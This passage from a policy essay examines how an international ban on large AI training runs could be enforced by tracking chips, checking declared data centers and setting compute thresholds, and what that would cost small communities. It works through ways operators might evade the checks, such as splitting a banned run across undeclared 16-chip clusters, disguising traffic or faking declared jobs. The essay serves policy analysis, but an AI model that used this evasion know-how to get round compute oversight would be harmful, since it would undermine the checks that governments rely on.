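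Their remaining reason is distributed training, in which several data centers train one model over long-distance links. They warn that groups of around 5,000 chips might together do a large training run. At Colossus's rate, 5,000 chips draw 7.5 MW, too little for Clymer's classifier to find. Twenty such sites would hold 100,000 chips and draw 150 MW, yet a satellite search might miss every one. A chip registry would at least show that 100,000 chips were missing.

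Public data also support tracking chips rather than searching for buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78 percent, to the companies that own them, but had located the buildings for only 15 percent. The comparison is a little unfair because Epoch searched only for large, visible sites, and a government with access to utility and permit records would find more.

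Detection would matter most at the start of a ban, when many chips are already in private hands. If the authorities then tracked every new chip, none would reach hidden sites, and the search could shrink. It would never end, because some of the old chips (1.5 percent, by Plan A's estimate) might stay hidden.

### The hunt for cryptocurrency miners

Utilities have already tried to find hidden cryptocurrency mining. Miners run machines around the clock to guess the answer to a numerical puzzle, and earn coins for correct guesses. Like AI chips, the machines run hot and draw power at a steady rate. Utilities have a strong reason to look for miners who steal electricity or buy it at subsidized prices.

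Malaysia's energy ministry told parliament in November 2025 that illegal cryptocurrency miners had cost the national utility about 4.6 billion ringgit ($1.1 billion) since 2020, at 13,827 premises. That averages about 330,000 ringgit per site. If electricity cost half a ringgit per kilowatt-hour and a typical mine ran for a year, it drew about 75 kW, enough for only 50 AI chips. A determined utility can therefore find sites far too small for a satellite search, though this rough estimate doesn't show how long the mines ran before being caught.

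Stealing electricity made the Malaysian miners easier to catch. A utility can compare the power that leaves a transformer with the total its customers' meters record, and a large difference suggests that somebody has bypassed a meter. An AI cluster whose owner paid the bills would create no such difference, and would look to the utility like any other customer with a steady load.

Iran shows how much computing can stay hidden even when a government is looking for it. The country began licensing cryptocurrency miners in 2019, banned all mining for about four months during the blackouts of 2021, and has offered rewards to informers. In 2025 a Tehran electricity official still put the number of active machines at about 427,000, more than 95 percent of them unlicensed, with a total draw of over 1,400 MW. That is enough to power more than 900,000 AI chips at 1.5 kW each. The estimate may be too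 high, since officials responsible for an unreliable grid have a reason to blame miners for blackouts.

Iran's experience doesn't transfer directly to AI, because mining machines hardly need to communicate and an owner can put three in a basement and thirty in a workshop. Chips that train a large model together need fast links, so developers gather them in one place. If distributed training removes that need, the search for AI chips will look more like Iran's search for mining machines.

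Mining has harmed neighbors directly. In 2021, police in Miri, in the Malaysian state of Sarawak, said that miners' illegal connections had led to fires that burned down three houses. The search for mines can also harm neighbors, because heat and high power use have many causes. In May 2021, police in the English West Midlands raided an industrial unit they thought was a cannabis farm, partly because a drone had detected a lot of heat. They found about 100 computers mining bitcoin. The miners were stealing electricity, so the raid did uncover a crime, though not the one police expected. The Malaysian total includes only the mines that investigators found, so it doesn't show how many innocent premises they searched.

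### What electricity records reveal about a home

An old-fashioned meter gives one total a month. A smart meter may record consumption every 15 minutes, or 96 times a day. An observer can often tell from those readings when the residents get up, go to bed or are away. Many appliances also draw power in recognizable patterns, so the readings can show when somebody runs a washing machine or charges a car.

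American courts give homes more protection against this kind of observation than industrial sites. In *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986), the Supreme Court allowed federal environmental officials to photograph a chemical plant from the air without a warrant. An authority could probably photograph a large data center's cooling towers from the air without a warrant too.

The leading case about heat from a home is *Kyllo v. United States* (2001). Federal agents suspected that Danny Kyllo was growing marijuana under hot lamps in his Oregon home. They pointed a thermal camera at the house from the street and saw that the garage roof and one wall were unusually warm. A judge then issued a search warrant based on the scan, informants' tips and Kyllo's utility bills, and the agents found more than 100 plants.

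The Supreme Court ruled, by five votes to four, that the scan was itself a search and required a warrant. Its rule covers devices that are not in general public use and that reveal details of a home that officers could otherwise learn only by entering. Under that rule, American officials could not routinely fly thermal cameras over farmhouses to look for chips. But the protection may weaken, because thermal cameras have become cheap and a future court might decide that they are now in general public use.

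In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), a group of residents objected after their Illinois city, which owns its electric utility, installed meters that recorded electricity use every 15 minutes. The federal appeals court agreed that collecting the data was a search, since the readings show what happens inside a home. It also rejected the argument that residents had voluntarily given the information to the utility, because people can hardly choose to live without electricity.

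The city still won. The court found the search reasonable because Naperville was using the data to run its grid and had no plan to prosecute anyone. The judges warned that they might decide differently if the city took readings more often or made them easier for the police to get. Searching the same data for hidden chips would come close to what the court warned about. The ruling binds only federal courts in three Midwestern states, and it concerned a city-owned utility. Private utilities raise other legal questions, and other countries have their own rules.

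A California case shows why the judges were concerned. For about a decade, Sacramento's public utility gave police information about homes with high electricity use to help them find cannabis growers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that helped bring the lawsuit, said the utility had passed on more than 33,000 tips. One plaintiff said sheriff's deputies came to his door and wrongly accused him of growing cannabis. In November 2025, a state judge ruled that the practice violated California's privacy law for electricity data.

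A search for AI chips could be much less intrusive than Sacramento's, because even a small cluster uses far more power than a home. A 24 kW load uses about 17,500 kilowatt-hours a month, compared with fewer than 900 for an average home. A utility could find such a customer from monthly totals and report only the accounts above a very high limit, without giving anyone the 15-minute readings. Some greenhouses and dairy farms would also exceed the limit, and someone would have to ask them why. The method fails if the owner spreads 16 chips over eight houses, and lowering the limit to catch him would flag many more innocent homes. A settlement that uses no grid electricity has no meter readings to search.

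### Checking what a declared site is doing

Plan A estimates that about 99 percent of AI computing power is in large sites that owners could declare, and that the initial monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. For new sites, Plan A estimates that monitoring would add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost, or $200 million to $2 billion for the $200 billion cluster projected for 2030. Nobody has yet installed these devices at scale.

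The checks themselves begin with an account of how the site used its chips. One chip running for one hour is a chip-hour, and 10,000 H100s running for 30 days provide 7.2 million of them. Suppose the operator shows that the site spent 7 million chip-hours answering customers' questions. That leaves 200,000 unexplained. An H100 that reaches 40 percent of its top speed does about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so the unexplained time was enough for:

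200,000 × 1.4 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP

The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. That is more than three times the computation unaccounted for this month, so the operator passes for the month. But if the same amount went missing every month, four months would be enough for a banned run, so inspectors have to keep a running total. At a site ten times as large, the same percentage of missing computation would be enough in about ten days. Larger data centers therefore have to account for a larger share of their computing time.

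The inspectors also need to check that the account is true. They can catch a large fraud by re-running a small random sample of the declared jobs on separate computers and comparing the results. If 1 percent of the declared jobs are false and inspectors re-run 300, the chance that they miss every false one is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent.

Doing this between rival governments is difficult. The separate computers would handle company secrets, so both sides have to trust them, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order." Chips can produce slightly different results from the same calculation because rounding errors depend on the order of the operations. Engineers have to control those differences before a mismatch can count as evidence of cheating. An operator might also design a forbidden job to look innocent when someone re-ran it.

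Another method is to limit how much data groups of chips can exchange. During training, groups repeatedly send each other corrections to the model's parameters, but a group running inference can often hold a complete model and send out only its answers. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to each other and a very slow connection to everything outside.

Suppose a site's outside connection is limited to 10 megabytes a second, enough for millions of words. Sending a full set of corrections for a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would take more than a day, and ordinary training sends a set after every step. Enforcing the limit would not expose customers' questions or the company's code. But developers are learning to compress corrections and send them less often. If they shrank each set a hundredfold, sending it would take 17 minutes, and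 training would be slow but possible. The limit would also hinder legitimate sites that produce video, which takes far more data than text.

### Which checks are ready

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) organizes these methods into six "layers," each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own. It covers uses of thousands of AI chips over several months and leaves out smaller activities, partly to avoid intruding on them. The working paper draws on existing research and 18 expert interviews, and had not been formally peer reviewed.

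Three of the layers rely on people and could begin first:

1. Whistleblower programs would protect and reward employees who report violations.
2. Inspectors would interview staff and look for inconsistencies in their answers.
3. Intelligence agencies would use informants, intercepted communications and hacking.

Governments have long experience with whistleblower programs, interviews and spying. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs ready to implement, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government that staffed a secret project with a few loyal people. Interviews have the same weakness, and a state may not believe what a rival's spies report.

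The other three layers rely on equipment:

4. Security features inside the chips would keep a trustworthy record of what they ran.
5. Network taps would copy data passing between chips, so that inspectors could compare it with the declared work.
6. Sensors would measure power use and similar signals to estimate how much computing took place, and inspectors would re-run samples of the declared jobs.

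Some chips already have built-in security features, which could eventually give inspectors the clearest view. But a government would have to trust chips that its rival might have designed or altered. Engineers could also add taps and sensors to existing data centers without replacing millions of chips. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but they expect that operators could get around all three kinds of equipment until researchers make substantial progress.

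Estimates of how long that would take differ widely. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that governments could verify compliance with rules for data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. Astral Codex Ten estimates one to two years for the technology in Plan A. The scientists who advise the UN found no consensus about devices that rival states could rely on. The most optimistic experts they cite expected production at scale in two years for tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic thought it impossible.

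The shorter estimates seem to be for a first working system, not one that has survived years of attempts to cheat it. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a system that engineers could add to existing data centers, but he calls it a working draft and asks specialists to find its mistakes. IFP recommends that government and industry build test facilities and one fully verifiable data center.

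If a ban began before the equipment was ready, inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips in data centers. If they couldn't tell what some chips were doing, the treaty would require the operator to switch those chips off, and the inspectors would check that they stayed off.

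## How small a cluster the rules must reach

The compute threshold determines how many owners have duties. Rules that start at 10,000 chips would cover a small number of companies and governments, while rules that start at a single gaming card would reach millions of homes. The published proposals start at very different sizes, and the limits in each would have to fall as training methods improve.

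### Limits on training runs and on clusters

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted limits both the size of a training run and the number of chips anyone may keep outside a monitored facility. Its limits on training are:

| Size of the run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No reporting or approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
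| Above 10²³ FLOP, for further training of a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

The operator of a run in the monitored band would submit the code and data in advance and use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve the run in writing before it began. The treaty's technical body could exempt uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology, even above 10²⁴.

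Scher and colleagues would rather regulate what a finished model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they count training operations instead. They set the ban's threshold slightly below the size of near-frontier models in August 2025. They did not expect models of that size to be dangerous, but they wanted a margin to allow for better algorithms.

The cluster limit is 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Anyone with more than that, in either computing speed or memory, would have to keep the chips in a declared facility. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, work on a job together, or are linked at more than 25 gigabits a second, which is faster than a home connection.

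The definition can include gaming cards, because it covers any hardware that an owner can effectively use for AI. According to IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, data-center chips train large models about three times as fast as gaming cards. At that ratio, 48 high-end cards in one building would match 16 H100s. An internet café with 60 high-end gaming computers might therefore have to declare itself, though almost no household would come near the limit.

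The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *How to not build AGI*, proposes capping the total computation behind any model's output at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the treaty's ceiling. He would also cap an AI system's running speed at 10²⁰ FLOP a second (about 100,000 H100s at full speed). Developers would have to report once they reached 10²⁵ FLOP in total or 10¹⁸ FLOP a second (about 1,000 H100s).

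The gap comes mainly from different aims. Aguirre's caps are meant to stop a runaway to superintelligence. He would handle weaker but still dangerous systems with strict liability for their developers and, later, licensing. He accepts that a compute cap probably won't prevent human-level AI unless the cap is quite low. Scher and colleagues want to stop earlier, before anyone builds a system that could automate AI research. They also reason that too high a ceiling could be disastrous, while the world would mostly just miss out on some useful models if the ceiling were too low.

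Aguirre's rules would apply to far fewer owners, since a site with several hundred chips would have nothing to report. But a community that refuses AI would depend on courts and regulators to control systems trained with less than 10²⁷ FLOP, and nobody knows whether those systems are safe.

### What 16 chips can do

If each H100 again averages 40 percent of its peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, 16 of them do:

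16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second

At that speed the cluster takes about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring would begin. It takes about six months to reach 10²³, the limit for further training of older models, and about five years to reach 10²⁴. It would take 5,000 years to reach Aguirre's cap.

Scher and colleagues calculate shorter times of 7.3 days to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. They assume that the chips average 50 percent of their peak speed and use 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast as the 16-bit numbers used for the figure of 10¹⁵.

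On either calculation, the cluster limit only slows an offender down. Someone who kept 16 chips running for two to five years could finish a banned run without owning enough hardware to have to declare it. Today that would be pointless, because the model would be obsolete long before it was finished. Under a ban lasting decades, other developers would not be pulling ahead, so a patient offender would lose much less by waiting. The model would still be no larger than those of 2025, so its danger would depend on how much training methods had improved.

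### Why a fixed limit weakens

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. They improve the design of the network, choose better training data, or find a better balance between the size of the model and the amount it reads. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor *g* each year, then after *t* years a model that once took *C* operations takes:

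*C* / *g*ᵗ

In Scher and colleagues' calculation, the computation needed to train a given model falls by a factor of three each year. After five years, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²⁴ / 3⁵, or about 4 × 10²¹. The 16-chip cluster could train it in a week, and the run would be too small to require reporting. If the factor were six, the model would take about 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations, and the cluster would finish in under six hours.

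The treaty lets officials lower the limits in response. The head of its technical body could lower them immediately if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both the United States and China agreed to keep it. Scher and colleagues say the limits would give the same assurance each year only if the largest unmonitored cluster shrank as fast as the computation needed for dangerous AI. If that computation fell by a factor of three each year, the limit would go from 16 H100s to about five after one year and two after two years. By the fourth year, it would be less than the computing power of a single high-end gaming card.

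If hardware keeps getting cheaper, even an unchanged limit would gradually reach small businesses and then enthusiasts. The price of a given amount of computing speed falls by about 30 percent a year, according to Scott Alexander's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026). At that rate, the equivalent of 16 H100s would cost about $84,000 after five years and $14,000 after ten. Aguirre concedes that his own rules would eventually cover smaller clusters and perhaps individual chips. A settlement without computers would still be below any limit, but more of its neighbors would exceed it.

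### How fast algorithms improve

Most published estimates of *g* are between two and ten, but some are far higher. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six, based on a 2024 study. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites a 2024 estimate of 2.83, meaning the computation needed halves every eight months. Scher and colleagues also take their factor of three from research published in 2024. All three figures appear to come from the same study, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent estimates would be.

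A more direct method is to compare the computation used by pairs of models with similar ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) did this and found that the computation needed fell by a factor of 2 to 400 per year, with a median of about 10. Its researchers had few data points and call the method quite unreliable. Small differences between models released close together can produce absurd results. If two models came out a month apart and the second needed a fifth of the computation, the yearly factor would be 5¹², or more than 200 million.

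*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives a range of 3 to 60 for the factor by which the computation needed falls each year. Over three years, that is a 27-fold reduction at the low end and a 216,000-fold reduction at the high end. Peter Barnett co-wrote the treaty with three others, and his wider range makes the treaty's position look less secure than the original factor of three did.

Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of average progress. An authority that lowered its limit on a fixed schedule could find the limit out of date as soon as somebody published a similar idea.

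Reasoning models also do better when they run for longer on a question, which a limit on training wouldn't prevent. But as Barnett points out, if the extra running time takes a lot of computation, perhaps only large clusters could supply it, and the authority would already be monitoring those.

### How much progress would continue under a ban

All these estimates cover years when companies were rapidly expanding their computing power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. A ban would stop that growth, and algorithmic progress might slow with it.

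*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* provides the best evidence for this, because it traces the gains to particular inventions and tests how their value changes with the size of the training run. It estimates that two changes account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. Developers moved from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one word at a time, to transformers, and later adopted the "Chinchilla" rule for dividing computation between a larger model and more training data. Both changes save proportionally more computation in large runs than in small ones.

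Suppose an invention cuts the computation needed tenfold for a frontier company's run of 10²⁴ operations, but only twofold for a run of 10²¹ operations by the owner of 16 chips. Estimates based on frontier models would then exaggerate how much small clusters gain. If nobody could make larger runs, inventions that help mainly at large scale would also stop being useful.

This result is encouraging for hardware monitoring, but the researchers extrapolated from experiments to larger runs, and the period they covered ended before reasoning models appeared. The next important invention might work just as well on a small cluster.

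Small experiments would also remain possible. Sixteen chips, together performing 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, could do about 20 runs of 10²² operations in a year, or 2,000 runs of 10²⁰. Researchers could try many ideas this way, but they couldn't find out whether the ideas work at the frontier. The possibility of such experiments is one reason the treaty limits research. Barnett thinks governments would need those limits to hold AI back for more than a few months.

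Restrictions on researchers would do much less if AI systems could do the research themselves. Barnett warns that such systems could make rapid progress using only inference, which the treaty would still allow in declared data centers. A ban would have a much better chance of slowing algorithmic progress if it started before such systems existed. Under Plan A, training would resume after a pause, so the shortage of computing power would slow research less than under a lasting halt.

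Nobody has measured progress under a ban, because there has never been one. Progress by a factor of 1.5 a year seems a reasonable guess for a strict ban that works well. At that pace, progress that now takes one year would take almost three.

### The argument that modest hardware is enough

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks the trend in today's algorithms is the wrong thing to study. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he predicts that large language models will never lead to superintelligence and that somebody will eventually find a very different method that needs far less computation. He guesses that about one gaming GPU could run a human-level system at human speed, and even train it from scratch.

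Byrnes's evidence is the human brain. He thinks the cortex, its outer layer, runs more or less one learning algorithm, using the same kind of unit repeated about 100 million times. People have used it to invent farming, science and rockets, though they didn't evolve to do any of these things. The instructions for building a brain fit in the genome, which is small, so the algorithm can't be very complicated. Byrnes concludes that a fairly simple general method of learning exists, and that language models make up for lacking it with enormous amounts of computation and engineering.

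Byrnes bases his hardware estimate on an earlier essay, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, which treats the brain's computation as an upper bound. If a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, about as many as an H100 at its peak, it would do about 6 × 10²³ over twenty years of growing up. That is less than the treaty's ceiling for a single training run, and 16 H100s could match it in about three years. Byrnes argues for a somewhat lower figure than the published estimate he starts from.

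If he is right, tens of thousands of people and organizations around the world could train a superintelligence once the method was known. He thinks governments would then gain only a little from knowing where the large data centers are and what they run.

One objection is that a method this powerful would be so profitable that somebody would already have found it. Byrnes admits that such sudden breakthroughs are rare, but answers that some simple ideas, such as wheels on suitcases, came surprisingly late, and that mathematicians have not solved the Riemann hypothesis despite a million-dollar prize. Still, researchers have tried for decades to work out how the cortex learns, and their failure suggests that the method is hard to find even if it is simple.

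The brain also shows only that a brain can learn efficiently. Engineers might need far more computation to get the same result from chips designed for other work. Evolution shaped the brain for hundreds of millions of years before any child began to learn, although the small genome limits how much knowledge evolution could have built in. Byrnes's essay mentions a forecast from the prediction site Metaculus that human-level AI will require orders of magnitude more computation than he thinks.

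Language models could also reach superintelligence first. Byrnes doesn't expect that but says people will probably find out soon. Barnett sees no clear sign that AI progress is slowing, which counts somewhat against Byrnes's view of language models but is little evidence of how much hardware a different method would need.

Supporters of the treaty mostly agree with Byrnes about the consequences of such a discovery but dispute how likely it is. Scher and colleagues say that other approaches to AI would probably use far less computation, and that their proposed agreement would fail if one of them succeeded. On present evidence, a brain-like method that runs on a gaming card looks possible but speculative, and a regime built on data centers would have no good way to stop it.

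### Training across many small sites

An offender who can't wait five years could divide the work among several small clusters. Finishing 10²⁴ operations in 100 days would take about 290 H100s running at 40 percent of their peak, or 18 clusters of 16 chips, and would cost about $9 million. Each cluster would be too small to need declaring on its own, but connecting them for a banned run would break the treaty. A run of 10²⁷ operations in the same time would take about 18,000 such clusters and cost $9 billion, a purchase that would be very hard to hide from the companies that sell chips.

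Slow connections make this harder than you would expect from the number of chips. For a model with 100 billion parameters, a full set of corrections at one byte each is 100 gigabytes. Sending it takes 32 seconds at the treaty's limit of 25 gigabits a second, and more than two hours over a home connection of 100 megabits a second. Compressing the corrections would shorten both times. The treaty also limits each undeclared cluster to 1,280 gigabytes of memory, which restricts how large a model each site can work on.

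*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that the largest successful decentralized training run so far reached only about 0.1 percent of the scale of a frontier model, and even that run used advanced AI chips at several sites. Alexander finds the small scale reassuring, because companies short of chips have a strong incentive to make decentralized training work and have still made little progress.

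Decentralized training may be far smaller than frontier training and still large enough to matter to MIRI's team. If a frontier run takes 10²⁷ operations, 0.1 percent of that is 10²⁴, the size at which the treaty's ban begins. Barnett suggests lowering the size limit for unmonitored clusters if decentralized training improves, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though a skilled offender might disguise it.

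### Phones, home computers and gaming cards

Home computers and phones together contain a great deal of computing power, but it is hard to combine. According to Alexander, Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world. He can just about imagine the Chinese government enlisting that many devices, but not in secret.

At present growth rates, the total computing power of consumer devices would double by the mid-2030s, or sooner if AI caused an economic boom. That would only halve the share of those devices needed. Plan A treats the doubling as a reason to consider limits on consumer chips.

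Better algorithms would make more difference. If they cut the computation needed by a factor of three each year, matching today's frontier model after five years would take 0.02 to 0.04 percent of today's devices. If the world has about 10 billion phones and computers, that is 2 to 4 million devices. A government, or a company whose software runs on many phones, might be able to use that many while attracting less attention. It would still have to coordinate millions of devices over slow connections, and its model would only match the frontier of five years earlier.

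Gaming cards are a more practical substitute because a buyer can put them all in one building. In a study written before GPT-5 came out, IAPS simulated how many of them Chinese organizations could stockpile through 2035. It found that a well-funded effort could collect hundreds of thousands, or even millions, over ten years. IAPS considers the scenario with the highest totals implausible, because purchases on that scale would probably lead the United States to tighten its rules. Better enforcement could cut the stockpile to about a third of its size.

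High-end gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-center chips and offer three to six times as much theoretical performance per dollar. IAPS found that a stockpile of these cards could be used to reproduce GPT-4 quickly and, within five years, could supply as much computation as IAPS expected GPT-5 to need. The stockpile would not keep up with the frontier, partly because IAPS expects the speed advantage of data-center chips to grow from three times to about five times by 2035.

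If three gaming cards can do the work of one data-center chip, 300,000 cards could replace 100,000 chips and finish a run of 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours. A registry that listed only data-center chips would miss them. But if each card drew 400 watts, they would use 120 MW before cooling, so the authorities could look for the building instead. The buyer would also have to be a government or a large company. Neither the stockpile nor the plan to enlist phones gives much reason to monitor individual owners of gaming computers, as long as training a dangerous model takes many thousands of cards.

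### How many years the light regime has

The rules impose only a light burden while they apply just to owners of more than 16 H100-equivalents. That threshold becomes hard to defend once 16 H100s can train a dangerous model in a reasonable time, such as a year. When a single gaming card can do the same, the authorities will have to monitor homes or give up the ban. Barnett thinks limits on computing power would probably be unworkable by then.

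The number of years until either point is:

ln(*D* / *W*) / ln(*g*)

*D* is the computation a dangerous model would take with today's algorithms, and *W* is the number of operations the hardware can do in a year. For 16 H100s, *W* is about 2 × 10²³, and for a high-end gaming card it is about 4 × 10²¹. Nobody knows *D*, so the table uses both the treaty's ceiling and Aguirre's cap as values for it.

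| Yearly factor *g* | 16 H100s, if *D* is 10²⁴ | One gaming card, if *D* is 10²⁴ | 16 H100s, if *D* is 10²⁷ | One gaming card, if *D* is 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (slowed by a ban) | 3.9 years | 13 years | 21 years | 31 years |
| 2 | 2.3 years | 7.9 years | 12 years | 18 years |
| 3 | 1.5 years | 5.0 years | 7.7 years | 11 years |
| 6 | 0.9 years | 3.1 years | 4.7 years | 6.9 years |
| 10 | 0.7 years | 2.4 years | 3.7 years | 5.4 years |
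| 60 | 0.4 years | 1.3 years | 2.1 years | 3.0 years |

The figures for 10²⁴ are probably too pessimistic, because Scher and colleagues set that ceiling below the level they considered dangerous. The figures for gaming cards are somewhat too optimistic, because they are based on cards that never improve. If a card's speed rose in line with a 30 percent yearly fall in the price of computing, the 11 years at a factor of three would shrink to about eight and a half.

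The slowest row roughly matches the expectation behind Plan A. Astral Codex Ten expects university-grade hardware to be able to train a dangerous AI within a few decades. It says agreements between governments that don't trust each other will then be impossible, since anyone could hide a few scattered supercomputers. Plan A is meant to be finished well before then.

Starting the ban late uses up much of this time. Suppose a dangerous model would have taken 10²⁷ operations to train in 2025, the computation needed falls threefold a year until 2030, and a ban then slows the decline to a factor of 1.5 a year. Sixteen H100s could train the model in a year by about 2037. If the same ban had begun in 2025, they could not have done so until around 2046.

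None of these figures applies if Byrnes is right. The regime could then stay light until somebody published the new method, and soon afterward a gaming card would be enough. He guesses that human-level AI is probably 5 to 25 years away. He expects very little warning, because getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence might take no more than 30 person-years of research.

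## What the regime would ask of a low-technology community

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has the lowest size limit of the published proposals, so it is the hardest test of whether hardware monitoring spares people who own none of the monitored hardware. The table applies the treaty's duties to four hypothetical communities.

| Duty | Off-grid Amish settlement | Village with phones and a clinic | Town with computers and a factory | Region hosting a data center |
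|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | None | None | Only if one site exceeds 16 H100-equivalents | Falls on the data center's owner |
| Reporting | None | None | Regular, if registered | Falls on the owner and perhaps the local utility |
| Inspection | Only on specific evidence | Only on specific evidence | Regular, if registered | Continuous at the site |
| Data collection | Satellite images | Perhaps a seller's record | Serial numbers, if registered | Cameras, power and network readings |
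| Restriction | No large cluster | No large cluster | Approval to move registered chips | Possible shutdown |
| Cost | Taxes | Taxes | Staff time, perhaps new equipment | Lost income, and a remote risk of attack |
| Overall burden | Almost nil | Very small | Small below the limit, real above it | Real |

### The settlement and the village

A settlement of forty Amish families without grid electricity or computers would have nothing to report under the treaty. Each state has 120 days to send the coalition's technical body a register of every cluster above the limit. A settlement without chips doesn't appear in the register, and its residents don't have to declare that they have none. No inspector visits to confirm it either. A challenge inspection requires "credible information about dangerous AI activities" and the agreement of both the United States and China.

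The regime would still affect these families slightly. Satellites would photograph their farms along with everyone else's. The United States and China would fund the treaty's technical body, so the families' taxes would help pay for it. If the American share were $1 billion a year, it would come to about $3 per resident.

A village of 600 people with phones, ten gaming computers and a clinic would have nearly as little to do. Ten high-end gaming cards equal about three H100s, and the village's would be spread across ten homes. Scott Alexander writes in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that nobody would need a license for a phone or laptop under Plan A.

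If the clinic bought a scanner whose server contained two H100s, the seller might have to record the sale, because the treaty calls for states to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent. Under Plan A, the clinic itself might have to register, accept inspections and get permission to resell the chips. Alexander describes these requirements for buyers of AI chips and mentions no minimum purchase. His example of a buyer is Google, so the plan presumably isn't aimed at clinics, but legislators would have to write an exemption into the law.

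The villagers' data could also reach inspectors indirectly. If the clinic sends X-rays to a city hospital that analyzes them with AI in a declared data center, inspectors might re-run a sample of the center's jobs, including the analysis of a villager's X-ray. Scher and colleagues want methods that keep sensitive user data from the inspectors, and the villager's privacy would depend on how well those methods work.

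### The factory town

Another town refuses AI but uses ordinary computers. Its furniture factory has 60 design workstations with high-end gaming cards. Nobody there trains or runs an AI model, but the cards are in one building and together have about as much computing power as 20 H100s, so they count as a cluster regardless of their use.

The factory would have to tell the government how many cards it has, their type and serial numbers, where they are, and how they are connected. The government would update its register at least every 90 days. Moving a card to another site would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. A broken card would count as a working one until officials certified its destruction.

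The factory might even have to keep its cards somewhere else. Scher and colleagues expect that some small clusters would be moved into larger data centers, where their owners could still use them remotely. They don't consider this overly onerous, since cloud customers already work that way, but a town that had decided to keep away from data centers might.

Several measures could reduce the burden on the factory. Inspectors may use different methods at different sites, depending on how likely a site is to do AI work, and a furniture maker would have a good case for the least intrusive ones. Governments could buy the cards or subsidize electricity at monitored sites. In the United States, the Constitution would require a government that seized the cards to compensate the owner. The simplest solution would be for the factory to sell 12 cards, which would bring it down to the limit. It would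 have to sell them before the treaty took effect, because the treaty forbids owners to break up a cluster to avoid registration.

A factory that made machines for testing or packaging AI chips would face tighter restrictions, even if it owned no AI chips. Each sale of those machines would require the consent of every member of the treaty's Executive Council, initially the United States and China.

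### The region with someone else's data center

Suppose the residents of a region refuse AI, but a cloud company leases land there for a data center with 10,000 chips. The company would do the paperwork, but residents would live near a site under continuous inspection, and those who worked there as electricians or cleaners would be on the inspectors' cameras. At the start of the regime, officials would also guard the largest sites and watch from the air for chip smuggling. If the company had to switch off chips that inspectors couldn't check, the region could lose rent and tax revenue.

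There is also a small risk of attack, because the treaty allows states to take "protective actions" against anyone building superintelligence in violation of its rules. These include sabotage, seizure and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI hardware. States must minimize harm to civilians "wherever practical." Scher and colleagues considered requiring data centers to be far from towns but decided against it, partly because they think a data center can probably be shut down without much harm to its surroundings.

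A strike on a site full of inspectors seems very unlikely. But if the national government expelled the inspectors and began a forbidden training run, people living nearby would be in danger because of a decision they had no part in. A region that controls its own land use can avoid this risk by refusing the lease. If the national government can overrule that refusal, the region could be exposed to the risk without its consent.

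### Whether a handful of companies is enough

*How to not build AGI*, by Aguirre, says that verifying a limit on AI computation "would only require involvement and cooperation of a handful of large companies," such as ASML, TSMC, Nvidia, AMD and Google. They would build controls into the chips, so that a chip could connect only to others on an approved list, or would stop working when its license expired. Overseers could rely on technical readings from the chips, with no direct access to a customer's data or models.

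His claim holds for the settlement and the village. It also holds for the furniture factory under his own limits, because reporting would start at about 1,000 H100s, or 100 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which he prices at about $5 million. It fails for the factory under the 16-chip limit, because the owner would have to deal with officials himself.

For the region with the data center, the claim depends on how trustworthy the controls are. Aguirre thinks the relevant chips already have the hardware for a first version of these controls. Scher and colleagues think owners could get around the controls in current chips. They expect good ones to take another two to five years to develop, with inspectors on site in the meantime. Scher's team has the safer position, because owners of existing chips would have the motive and the time to look for flaws.

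Alexander compares Plan A's rules with those for addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies register and accept inspections, and he says most people who don't make Xanax never notice. The comparison is imperfect because pharmacies also record each patient's purchase in a database that every doctor in the state can consult. Chip rules would create no such record for households that didn't buy AI chips.

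### Rules about objects and exemptions for groups

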